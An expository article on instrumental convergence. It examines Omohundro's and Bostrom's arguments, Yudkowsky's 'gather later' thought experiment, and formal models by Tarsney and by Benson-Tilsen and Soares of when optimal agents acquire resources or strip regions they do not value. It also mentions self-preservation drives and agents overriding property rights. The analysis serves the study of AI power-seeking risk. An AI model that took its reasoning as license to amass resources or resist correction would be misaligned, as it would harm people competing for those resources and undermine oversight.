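# Early resource acquisition by capable agents in simplified decision models

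## Agents, goals and the claim that most goals need resources

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. Gathering resources is the usual example. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and one whose only goal is to cure cancer both need energy, materials and computing power, so both have a reason to collect them. Since the late 2000s, AI safety researchers have used the claim to argue that a very capable AI system could end up competing with people for resources even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. Much of this work is verbal argument, but some of it uses small mathematical models in which an agent faces a choice so simple that a reader can work out the best move and see whether it involves gathering resources, or at least keeping the power to gather them later.

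### Goals, outcomes and policies

Suppose a woman wants to be at her brother's wedding in Lisbon. Being there is a *final goal* because she values it for its own sake. A plane ticket and the money to pay for it are *instrumental goals* because she wants them only to help her get to the wedding. Other passengers on her flight may have different final goals, such as surfing or closing a business deal, but a ticket and money serve those goals too. A *convergent instrumental goal* is one that would serve most final goals in this way. Money is also a *resource*, which here means anything that makes further actions available to whoever has it, including energy, matter and computing power.

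A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose the woman's utility function assigns 1 to seeing the ceremony, 0.6 to arriving only in time for the dinner, and 0 to missing the wedding, and that nothing else matters to her, including the cost of the trip. When a choice could lead to several outcomes, its *expected utility* is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If Saturday morning's flight has an 80% chance of landing in time for the ceremony and a 20% chance of landing in time only for the dinner, its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92.

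She could also fly on Friday evening. There is a 90% chance that this flight leaves and she sees the ceremony, and a 10% chance that the airline cancels it and refunds her weeks later. After a cancellation, she can either buy a seat on Saturday's flight or go home. If she can afford a second ticket, she can still take Saturday's flight, which is worth 0.92, so choosing Friday is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.992. If she can't, a cancellation leaves her with 0 and choosing Friday is worth only 0.90, so waiting for Saturday is better.

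This problem can be drawn as a *decision tree*. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) builds such trees from choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch; chance nodes, where each branch has a probability; and final outcomes at the tips. A tree is solved by working back from the tips, as in the calculation for Friday. A *policy* is a complete plan for the tree, such as "fly on Friday, and if the airline cancels, buy a seat for Saturday." "Fly on Friday" alone is only part of that policy. An *optimal policy* is one that no available policy outscores on the agent's own utility function, though others may tie with it.

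The spare fare raises her best expected utility from 0.92 to 0.992 and changes her first move, although she will need it only one time in ten and her utility function doesn't include money. It has these effects because she gives up nothing to get it. If she could earn it only by working on Friday evening, she would miss the Friday flight, and her expected utility would be 0.92, the same as without the money.

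### States, rewards and patience

Researchers commonly use a *Markov decision process* to model problems where success depends on how things go over time rather than on a final outcome. It consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, and transitions, which give the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state the agent passes through, and a *policy* specifies what the agent does in every state.

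Say the woman decides to move to Lisbon for good, and that each day there earns a reward of 1 and each day in Leeds earns 0. To add up rewards that arrive at different times, the model needs a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each period of delay. At a discount factor of 0 the agent considers only immediate reward, and at 1 it counts all future rewards equally, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. With a discount factor of 0.9, arriving tomorrow and staying is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. Arriving a day later is worth 8.1, a tenth less. With a discount factor of 0.5, which describes a less patient agent, the same delay halves the value from 1 to 0.5. At a discount factor of exactly 1 the sum grows without limit, so modellers usually compare the average reward per day over the long run instead, which a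 one-day delay does not change.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that choosing the policy with the greatest expected sum of rewards is a case of maximizing expected utility, so the two kinds of model share a principle. They differ in the preferences they allow. In Tarsney's trees, the utility function can rank final outcomes in any order, while the standard Markov model calculates the value of a whole history from rewards for single states. A tree can easily represent a preference for seeing Porto before Lisbon, but the Markov model can do so only if its states record where the agent has already been.

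### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The claim that most goals need resources entered the AI literature through the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in a conference volume in February 2008) described "drives" to be expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. A drive here is a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. The drive toward resources rests on the physical premise that all computation and physical action use up space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). The article *Instrumental convergence* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, quotes his conclusion as the original statement of the claim: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources."

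Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to pay for chess books and tutors, so acquiring both becomes a subgoal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added that agents have a reason to acquire resources early, because an agent that gets them sooner can use them for longer, and the first agent to reach them can keep others out.

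The argument assumes that an advanced system will maximize expected utility, and Omohundro also gave a reason for this assumption. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, he cited a theorem from economics that any agent that does not behave like an expected-utility maximizer can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up better off. Omohundro argued that a system able to inspect and improve itself would look for such faults and remove them. Tarsney adopts expected-utility maximization as a working assumption but is sceptical that arguments from sure losses can establish it. An agent that never meets anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies may also lose very little by keeping them.

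The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the list of drives into a general thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) first argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. If this is true, knowing that a system is intelligent reveals little about its final goals. Under the *instrumental convergence thesis*, some prediction is still possible, because certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. The thesis infers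 what agents will do from what would help them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that agents will pursue such things from the claims that these things would be useful to them and that agents will pursue them to a catastrophic degree.

Bostrom argued that a machine could have reason to keep acquiring resources even if it had no society to impress. People accumulate wealth far beyond their needs largely for status, friends and influence, but advanced technology could turn basic resources to almost any use, including faster and longer computation, backup copies and defences. It would also make them easy to acquire, since one self-copying space probe could in time open up much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about one small region could use matter from outside it to protect that region and to calculate how best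 to arrange it. Bostrom added that an agent without an easy way to acquire resources may not find the effort worthwhile, and neither may one whose rivals already hold whatever is within reach.

### Buying a ticket without a ticket-buying drive

The argument doesn't assume that agents have an appetite for resources, though the word "drive" suggests one. Arbital illustrates the difference with air travel. Passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere and expect the ticket to get them there. It would be a mistake to conclude, because everyone on board needed a ticket, that they all enjoy buying tickets and would probably buy another from anyone who offered. A woman flying from Leeds to her brother's wedding would turn down a ticket to anywhere else, and if he moved the wedding to Leeds, she wouldn't buy one at all. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for a similar reason. Most adults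 file tax returns, which keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

A highly capable agent with utility function U picks the policy π that maximizes E[U | π], the expected utility of following π. Let X be the set of policies that involve acquiring resources. Resource acquisition is convergent if, for most choices of U, the maximizing policy is probably in X. U does not need to contain a term for resources.

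The argument has to show that no policy outside X does better, not just that a strategy beats doing nothing. For a traveller who cares only about getting to San Francisco, paying one seller $20,000 for a ticket beats staying at home, but buying from another seller for $400 is better.

An agent that gathers resources only as a means will also behave differently from one that desires them for their own sake. A paperclip maximizer would not tear down a working paperclip factory for its metal while the factory still had paperclips to make. A separate desire for metal could even lead it to hoard material it should be turning into paperclips. Arbital allows that some systems may acquire such desires as well. Natural selection gave people curiosity, a liking for information in addition to the practical reasons to seek it, and some ways of developing AI might do something similar.

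### Why the argument moved into models

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) described the debate over whether most goals need resources as "purely philosophical" until then. People were divided by intuition, and both sides had plausible arguments but no way to settle the question. Some found the claim obvious. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Others found the claim preposterous. One critic, Waser, argued that cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent systems would have to become ethical. Others suspected that people who worried about such machines were attributing human appetites to them.

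Anyone who builds a model has to write down what the agent can do, what each action produces and what the agent values. A critic can then check whether the conclusion follows and identify the premise it depends on. In the wedding example, that premise is that having the spare fare costs nothing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their theorems are not difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro convincing. They wanted to find out which assumptions would lead an agent to trade, leave part of the world alone, or take what is there.

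Tarsney observes that the existing theorems assume either a particular kind of goal, such as a discounted sum of rewards, or a particular kind of world, such as one made up of separate regions. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, so each theorem supports only part of it.

### Capability as optimality

Most of these models represent a highly capable agent as one that follows an optimal policy. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does so explicitly and calls this a reasonable formalization of high intelligence. It fits a common definition of intelligence, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarizes as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. It also fits Bostrom's use of "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends.

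There is also a practical argument for this choice. A person watching a strong chess program cannot tell its moves from those of a player that always picks the move most likely to lead to checkmate. Anyone who could spot a consistent error in the program's play would know how to play better. So an observer much weaker than the agent may as well assume that it makes the best available move. The observer can then predict with some confidence who will win, though not what the next move will be.

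An optimal agent makes no mistakes, and the time it spends thinking doesn't count against it. Turner and colleagues grant that in complicated environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, so showing that the results apply to trained systems requires a further argument. An agent can also be optimal whatever its goal is. If the woman's utility function assigned 1 to missing the wedding and 0 to everything else, her optimal policy would be to stay in Leeds, and the spare fare would be worth nothing to her.

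## The first-move choice between gathering resources and never gathering them

In the Arbital article on instrumental convergence, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, imagines the real world as an extremely complicated game. A highly capable player must first choose between two moves, "Gather more resources later" and "Never gather any more resources later". Yudkowsky argues that an observer can be fairly confident the player will choose to gather, even without knowing what the player wants or how it would gather resources.

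A citation record at the Social Science Research Council lists Yudkowsky as the author of the Arbital article. *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, on the forum LessWrong, dates Arbital's writing on alignment to about 2015 to 2017, which fits the article's description of machine learning "as of 2016". Arbital never became popular, and LessWrong republished the article in 2025.

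### Predicting a player stronger than oneself

Yudkowsky was trying to get around a difficulty with any agent smarter than its observer. Deep Blue was the IBM chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov, so to build a program that could beat him, they had to give up predicting its moves. They still knew that it would try to win, and the stronger they made it, the surer they could be that it would succeed.

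*Vingean uncertainty* means being less confident about an agent's actions but more confident about where those actions will lead. It is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write that story.

An onlooker can expect a player to win without being able to predict its moves. In an example from Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an onlooker writes down, on each turn, how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move. Deep Blue is then replaced with RandomBlue, a program that picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The onlooker's forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but he should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. A move he thought unlikely is probably a good one he missed if Deep Blue makes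 it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does. He is confident in Deep Blue because he knows it selects moves for their chances of winning, which his probabilities don't reflect.

An observer of a chess game knows the players' goal, but Yudkowsky wanted to predict something about an agent whose goal is unknown. Someone who found superconducting cables carrying high-voltage current on a distant planet would guess that intelligent beings had built them to move energy efficiently, even without knowing what the energy was for. Diamonds and paperclips have almost nothing in common, but a manufacturer of either would want a good way of moving energy. The observer can predict that the manufacturer's plan will be one of the many that move energy efficiently, but not how the cables will be designed or what the final product will be. In the first-move choice, the observer likewise tries to predict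 whether an agent will gather resources without knowing its goal.

Yudkowsky is confident because he thinks a choice between two moves is simple enough for an observer to make a good guess at the best one. But a question with only two possible answers can still be hard. An onlooker may have no idea whether Deep Blue will next move a pawn or another piece. It is easy to predict that Deep Blue won't resign before its first move, because resigning gives up every chance of winning and a player that plays on can still resign later. Arbital allows an exception to Vingean uncertainty in domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play, but the world behind the first-move choice is neither simple nor closed. An observer can therefore predict the first move only if choosing "never gather" is enough like resigning.

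### Comparing the best policy on each side

As before, X is the set of policies that involve acquiring resources, which here means acquiring more of them at some point in the game. Its complement, written ¬X, contains every policy in which the player never does. For a given utility function U, let V(X) be the expected utility of the best policy in X:

V(X) = the maximum of E[U | π] over all policies π in X

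and let V(¬X) be the same thing for ¬X. If V(X) is larger than V(¬X) for the great majority of utility functions, an observer who doesn't know which one the player has can bet on X.

This bet can fail in three ways. First, the player might not be good at finding its best policy. Yudkowsky expects convergence to grow stronger as agents improve, because two very strong chess engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks lead them to different answers. Second, the player might have an unusual goal for which V(¬X) is larger. Someone who treasures a particular oak tree won't cut it down for wood, even though most of the goals she could have had would favour cutting it down. Third, the observer may have compared the two maxima wrongly, which is easy to do because nobody can list all the policies in either class.

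### A test with short programs

What counts as "the great majority" of goals? Yudkowsky proposed a test in a part of the Arbital article that he called a semiformalization. It treats a utility function as a program that takes a description of an outcome and returns a number. The steps are these:

1. Choose a simple programming language, such as the language of Turing machines (a minimal mathematical model of a computer) or Python 2 without most of its libraries, and a way of writing its programs as strings of bits.
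2. Take all the programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long.
3. Keep the ones that work as utility functions, run in a realistic amount of time, and are regular enough that a realistic amount of computing power can find policies that score well on them.
4. Ask whether at least 90% of the remaining utility functions have their best findable policies in X. If so, X is instrumentally convergent.

Yudkowsky stipulates the kind of language, the range of lengths and the filter, and calls the 90% threshold arbitrary. He doesn't calculate the percentage that the threshold applies to. X passes if, given what we believe about the universe, "in an intuitive sense it sure looks like" the percentage is at least 90%, which somebody has to judge by thinking about examples. Calculating the percentage would be infeasible because the range contains about 2 × 10^301 strings of bits, and somebody would have to find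 the best real-world policy for each one that survived the filter.

The examples may also be unrepresentative of the whole set. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings, so about half of the strings in the range have the full 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of ordinary text. Before the filter, a typical member of the set is therefore an arbitrary string close to the maximum length, whereas paperclips and diamonds are goals that a person would think of. Whether a 125-character program could specify a paperclip depends on what is built into the language for describing outcomes, which Yudkowsky leaves unspecified. Other ways of counting goals could give different percentages.

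Earlier versions of the first-move passage, preserved in the article's revision history on LessWrong, tied it more closely to this test. In a sentence missing from the later version, Yudkowsky wrote that "gather later" would be a good guess even for a player whose utility function was drawn at random from a computational language, as long as the player was good at working out which policies would achieve its goals. Yudkowsky also warns against reading the 90% as a forecast, because it describes a share of possible agents, and engineers might deliberately build one of the rest.

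### Permission to gather and an obligation to gather

Yudkowsky's wording leaves it unclear what the player commits to by choosing "Gather more resources later". It could mean that the player may gather later but doesn't have to, or that it must gather something at some point. Under either reading, "Never" commits the player to not gathering.

Under the permissive reading, a player that chooses "gather later" can follow any policy in X, and it can also follow any policy in ¬X, because nothing stops it from leaving resources alone forever. The most it can achieve is therefore the larger of V(X) and V(¬X), and for every utility function

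max(V(X), V(¬X)) ≥ V(¬X).

The choice between gathering resources and never gathering them is a case of *option inclusion*, because gathering leaves open everything that never gathering does, and possibly more. Gathering is therefore at least as good, so V(X) ≥ V(¬X). The inequality is strict exactly when some policy that gathers beats every policy that doesn't. Otherwise the two opening moves are equally good.

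Under the obligatory reading, the player gives up everything in ¬X when it chooses to gather. It gets V(X), which can be higher or lower than V(¬X).

Three examples with invented values show how the choice depends on the agent's goal. A paperclip maker can produce 10 paperclips from the metal it already has, or 30 if it collects more. A second agent wants only to maximize the probability that a button stays pressed. It can reach 0.990 with what it has, or 0.999 if it gathers material to build a fortress around the button and energy to maintain the fortress. A third agent wants a lake to stay untouched. The lake is certain to stay that way if the agent leaves the world alone, but any gathering has a 20% chance of disturbing it.

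| Goal | Best value without gathering | Best value with gathering | "Gather later" as permission | "Gather later" as obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paperclips | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Probability that the button stays pressed | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Probability that the lake stays untouched | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If "gather later" means the agent may gather resources later but doesn't have to, it is better than "never" for the agents that care about the paperclips and the button, and equally good for the agent that cares about the lake. If it means the agent must gather resources later, it is worse than "never" for the agent that cares about the lake, so that agent would choose "never".

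The lake example assumes that nothing else threatens the lake. If a mining company had plans for the site and the lake had only a 0.7 chance of surviving without the agent's help, an agent that could raise this chance to 0.8 by buying the surrounding land would gather resources. So a goal that seems to require leaving things alone may still favour gathering. Bostrom made a similar point about an agent that cares only about one small region and uses matter from outside to protect it.

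The two readings support different conclusions. Yudkowsky's definition of convergence compares X, which contains only policies that actually gather, with ¬X, whereas a guarantee about permission compares ¬X with the set of all policies. That guarantee would hold even if gathering were a mistake for every goal considered, since the player could keep its permission and never use it. To conclude that the player will gather, and not just keep the option, one has to show that V(X) is larger than V(¬X) for most goals, and option inclusion can't show that.

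### What option inclusion guarantees

The inequality also holds only under certain conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the general form, which is that enlarging the set of policies an agent can follow cannot lower the best expected value it can attain. In the paper, this requires that the agent's objective, history and model of the environment stay fixed, and that the old options keep their values and remain available with no added penalty. If keeping the permission to gather lowered the player's payoff, "never" could be the better move. "Never" could also be better if people trusted an agent more once it had given up gathering for good, because the agent would then get some cooperation that it would not get by choosing "gather later".

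Tarsney also assumes that agents are certain their utilities won't change and that they will go on maximizing expected utility. An agent that doubted this about itself could have a reason to choose "never". The assumption rules out cases like that of a smoker trying to quit, who may do well to throw out her cigarettes, although keeping them leaves more options open, because she expects that she would later choose to smoke them and now wants to prevent that.

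Under these conditions, Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not, though not certain, to choose the larger set of options. A random agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over another. The proof compares the *lotteries* that two choices make available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. Suppose one choice offers every lottery the other does and at least one more that the agent couldn't get by mixing the others. Then some utility function ranks the extra lottery above all the rest, and so does every utility function close enough to it. The agent has some chance of having one of these utility functions, which make the larger set strictly better. If its utility function doesn't make the larger set strictly better, the two choices tie and the agent picks between them with equal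 probability.

The probability that a random agent chooses the larger set of options depends on the chance p that the extra options are strictly better for it. The agent takes the larger set whenever they are and half the time when they aren't, so the probability is p + (1 − p)/2. If being allowed to gather resources benefits only 2% of random agents, 51% will still choose to keep that option. That 51% includes 49 percentage points of agents that chose by coin toss and could have done just as well without ever gathering anything. An observer who sees an agent choose "gather later" therefore learns very little about whether it will gather.

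Tarsney also describes a condition under which the larger set is strictly better for any agent that prefers some outcomes to others. For every lottery the agent could get before, the larger set must let it shift a little probability from any outcome that lottery might produce to any other. The agent can then always improve on its old best option. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may work roughly like this, but admits that supposing they help with every end takes quite a bit of idealization. The agent that cares about the undisturbed lake is a counterexample, because it can already make its favourite outcome certain and no further resource could raise the probability.

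Tarsney quotes an objection from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who was discussing a similar notion of power. Gallow thinks the thesis "Cost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable" follows from the meaning of "cost-free", and is uninteresting because it is so easy to establish. Tarsney grants that his proof is elementary, and that real choices rarely if ever leave open everything their alternatives do. He compares it to a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1966, which shows that free information never makes an expected-utility maximizer worse off, because the agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. Information is almost never literally free, but people still find the theorem useful as an approximation.

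How well the approximation fits the first-move choice depends on how the choice is set up. Yudkowsky describes a pure declaration at the start of the game, with no penalty for either move, so the permissive inequality holds almost by definition. A real agent that wanted to keep its power to gather might have to build something or turn down an offer, giving up some options to keep others.

### What gathering has to beat

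If the permissive result is nearly trivial, the argument depends mainly on the claim that V(X) exceeds V(¬X) for most goals. Showing that resources would help is not enough to establish this claim, though people often defend it that way. The $20,000 ticket to San Francisco was also better than staying at home, but it was a poor choice because the $400 ticket was available.

Both of the traveller's options involve buying a ticket, however, so the prediction "she will buy a ticket" is still correct after she finds the cheaper seat, even though "she will pay $20,000" is now wrong. Similarly, Yudkowsky thinks it reasonable to guess that the best policy for most goals is some way of acquiring resources, but he is much less confident that it is mining them with pickaxes. A prediction about a broad class of policies is more likely to be right because most of the better policies found later will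 also belong to that class, but it gives the observer less information about what the agent will do.

A harder case is a policy that gathers no resources and that nobody has imagined. Yudkowsky supposes that a paperclip maximizer with no opposition could make 10^55 paperclips by spreading as far as possible and using most of the matter it reached. This plan sets a minimum for V(X) even if the agent would do something else, because an agent that finds the best policy should make at least as many paperclips as any policy an observer can describe would. The agent would stay out of X only if some policy that never gathers resources made even more, such as 10^60. Yudkowsky finds this unlikely, and adds that anyone whose plans are safe only if it is true should flag it as a "load-bearing assumption".

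Describing one plan is enough to set a minimum for V(X), but the argument also needs a maximum for V(¬X). That maximum must hold for every policy in ¬X, including those that only a much more capable agent would find. Vingean uncertainty makes such a maximum difficult to establish, because an observer who can't predict Deep Blue's next move should hesitate to claim that ¬X contains no clever policy.

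An agent that owns one tonne of steel and never acquires more matter can make at most a million one-gram paperclips, however clever it is, unless our understanding of matter is badly wrong. The observer can be confident of this limit without predicting any of the agent's moves. Many other goals have no such limit. An agent that wants to prove a theorem, for example, might find a shortcut that lets it finish on the computer it already has, and the observer would have to know a good deal of mathematics to rule that out. So the case for V(X) is strongest for goals that require large amounts of matter or energy, and it relies more on intuition for other goals.

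We can use the same kind of comparison to reject a claim of convergence. Some people have proposed that trading with humans and respecting their property is a convergent strategy, because a paperclip maximizer would get more paperclips that way than by doing nothing. Yudkowsky replies that if the maximizer could make 10^55 paperclips by ignoring property rights, and nobody can see how to make as many while respecting them, we should give the proposal a very low probability until someone describes a lawful plan that does better.

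### How much "never" leaves undecided

A policy belongs to ¬X only if the player never again acquires any resource of any kind, not even a joule of energy. All other policies are in X, including one that picks up a single scrap of wire in a thousand years and one that takes apart every star within reach. Such a large class can easily contain the best policy, and an observer who knows that it does still knows very little about when the player will gather, how much, or from whom.

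Suppose that the paperclip maker can end up with 30 paperclips if it collects good metal from a distant mine, or 12 if it uses a heap of scrap next to its factory, but it can't use both. It first chooses "gather later" over "never", whether "gather later" permits gathering or requires it, and then leaves the heap alone. An observer who predicted from the first move that it would take the nearest metal would be wrong. Whether an agent gathers a particular resource depends on the effort, delay and risk involved, which can't be inferred from its first move.

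Thorstad uses his own attitude to money as an example. He is sure that money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to keep receiving a monthly salary. If he had to choose between earning more money later and never getting any more, he would presumably not choose "never". But it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

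## What counts as a resource, and when an agent takes it from a place it does not care about

The first-move choice does not determine where an agent will get its resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares studied one form of this question with a model in which the universe is divided into separate regions and an agent cares what happens in only some of them. They worked out when the agent takes resources from a region it does not care about.

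### Regions and a pool of resources

At each time step, every region i is in some state sᵢ, and the agent chooses an action aᵢ for that region. The region's next state depends only on those two things:

next state of region i = Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ)

The agent also has a pool of resources. At each step it allocates parts of the pool to different regions, without giving the same item to two of them, and it can leave the rest unallocated. The part that goes to region i, written Rᵢ, determines which actions the agent can take there. A second rule gives what comes back:

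resources returned from region i = Fᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ)

The pool at the next step is what the agent left unallocated plus what the regions return. An action may use up fuel and return nothing, or it may return more than went in. It may also need a machine that comes back unchanged. The agent can always halt, even in a region that gets no resources.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, resources include anything that makes actions available. Technology counts, since making iron requires a furnace as well as ore and fuel. The model can also represent space travel by preventing the agent's actions from affecting a distant region until the agent has obtained and spent whatever the journey requires.

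The agent's utility function assigns a number to the final state of each region and adds the numbers up:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The pool doesn't appear in this sum, so leftover resources are worth nothing at the end. A policy lists the agent's actions and allocations for every step and finishes with a halt in every region. Nothing in the model happens by chance, so a fixed list does as well as a plan that reacts to events. The agent follows an optimal policy, but the model has no rule for choosing among tied policies.

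### Cheap lunches and free lunches

An agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every state the region could be in. Anything the agent does there must then be for its effect on other regions.

A *null action* returns nothing that the agent didn't put in. In symbols, Fᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) ⊆ Rᵢ. Null actions can still do damage, such as flattening a city and carrying nothing away. Picking up even one useful brick is not a null action, because the agent gains a resource.

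A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a single region in which every action returns at least what it used and at least one action returns something new. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. Gathering fallen apples is a free lunch. Picking apples from the top of the tree is only a cheap lunch, because the agent needs a ladder but gets it back. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a policy if it uses only resources that the policy allocates to that region or to no region, so the ladder can't be allocated to another region at the same time.

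The paper describes cheap lunches as actions that eventually return the resources they use, and gives the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later produce enough to replace it. Its definition is stricter and requires every single action to return what it used, so the panels qualify only if one time step is long enough for them to replace that energy. The proofs need the strict version because a policy might want the energy for something else before the panels have replaced it. Bensinger (2015), summarizing the paper in *From the MIRI Blog* for the research institute behind it, wrote that agents will nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to if the resources are useful enough to outweigh what extraction uses up. The theorems don't cover investments that return their resources only after a delay, though his is a natural reading of the paper.

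### When taking is allowed and when it is required

Suppose an agent cares only about how many jars of jam are on a kitchen shelf that holds ten. The kitchen is next to an orchard full of apples, which the agent does not care about. The kitchen and the orchard are separate regions.

Under Theorem 1, *some* optimal policy includes a non-null action in region i if the agent is indifferent to that region and an optimal policy b is compatible with a cheap lunch there. If b already includes such an action, the result holds. Otherwise, the agent can follow b everywhere else and carry out the cheap lunch in region i. Every action in the lunch returns what it used, so at each step the pool contains at least what it would have contained under b, and the agent still has enough resources for everything b does elsewhere. The other regions end up in the same states as under b, and although region i may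 not, the agent values all of that region's states equally, so the new policy is also optimal.

A free lunch is compatible with every policy, so in that case the result holds whatever the agent wants from the other regions.

If the kitchen already has enough apples for ten jars, the agent can pick more or leave them on the tree, and both policies are optimal. Theorem 1 implies that we can't prove the agent will leave the orchard alone, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to pick. The authors' informal summary makes the stronger claim that the agent will take any action that enlarges its pool unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. But when the two policies tie, even a slight preference for leaving apples on the tree would be enough to keep the agent out of the orchard.

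To show that *every* optimal policy takes something, Benson-Tilsen and Soares need the resources to be useful. Let u be the highest total utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any new resources from region i. Theorem 2 requires a plan b for those other regions and a compatible cheap lunch in region i that supplies the extra resources b needs, at the times it needs them. It also requires that

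U(b) > u.

If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal policy then includes a non-null action there. Region i has a constant value, k, so the plan and the lunch together are worth U(b) + k. A policy that takes nothing new from region i leaves the other regions with only the resources they would have had anyway, so it is worth at most u + k. This is less than U(b) + k, so the policy can't be optimal.

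In the kitchen, let there be apples for only six jars. Then u is 6, U(b) is 10, and every optimal policy picks apples.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about region i to a limited degree. Let Δᵢ be the largest difference in utility between any two states of the region. Every optimal policy still takes something if

U(b) > u + Δᵢ.

The proof compares the worst case for taking with the best case for not taking. If the agent takes the lunch, its total utility is at least U(b) + min Uᵢ, even if region i ends in its worst state. If it takes nothing, its total is at most u + max Uᵢ, even if region i ends in its best state. Since max Uᵢ − min Uᵢ = Δᵢ, the condition makes the first total larger. A jam-maker that values the sight of the orchard at no more than three jars will pick apples, since 10 is more than 6 + 3.

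A single non-null action, such as taking one apple, satisfies the conclusion of each theorem. Stronger claims about how much an agent takes require more detail about the world.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe an example they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

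Suppose regions h and a have four bits each, with all 1s in h and all 0s in a. Each intact 1 in region h is worth w, each 1 in region a is worth 1, and the agent starts with no energy. If it leaves h alone, it has to get energy from region a's own bits. It burns two of them to flip the other two, so region a ends with two 1s. If it burns everything in h instead, it gets four units of energy and can flip all four bits in region a.

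It could also burn only part of h:

| Bits burned in h | 1s in a at the end | Total utility | Total if w = 0.25 | Total if w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 + 4w | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 + 3w | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 + 2w | 3.50 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 + w | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Burning all of h is better than leaving it alone when 4 > 2 + 4w, that is, when w is below one half. Above one half, leaving h alone is best, and at exactly one half, burning none, two or all four of its bits gives the same total. The threshold is one half because each additional 1 in a requires burning two bits from h. One replaces the energy the agent would otherwise get from burning a bit in a, and the other supplies the energy to flip that bit.

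Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. The best total in a is u = 2 without energy from h and U(b) = 4 with it. The value of h ranges from 0, when it has no 1s, to 4w, so Δ = 4w and the condition is again 4 > 2 + 4w. Burning h is a free lunch that yields one unit of energy per step, as fast as the agent can flip bits in a.

The match is exact because burning all of h takes it from its best possible state to its worst. In other cases the theorem can miss an incentive to take resources. Suppose h starts with two 1s and two 0s, and w is 0.6. The range of values for h is still 4w, or 2.4. Since 4 is less than 2 + 2.4, Theorem 3 doesn't apply. But the 0s in h contribute nothing to the agent's utility and burn as well as 1s do. If the agent burns only the 0s, it can get three 1s in a and keep two in h, for a total of 4.2. The best it can do without burning anything in h is 3.4, so every optimal policy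 takes energy from h.

The paper has a similar example in which the agent burns a 0 in a region it values more and spares a 1 in a region it values less. When the agent burns a bit, it loses the value that bit currently contributes, and a 0 contributes nothing in any region.

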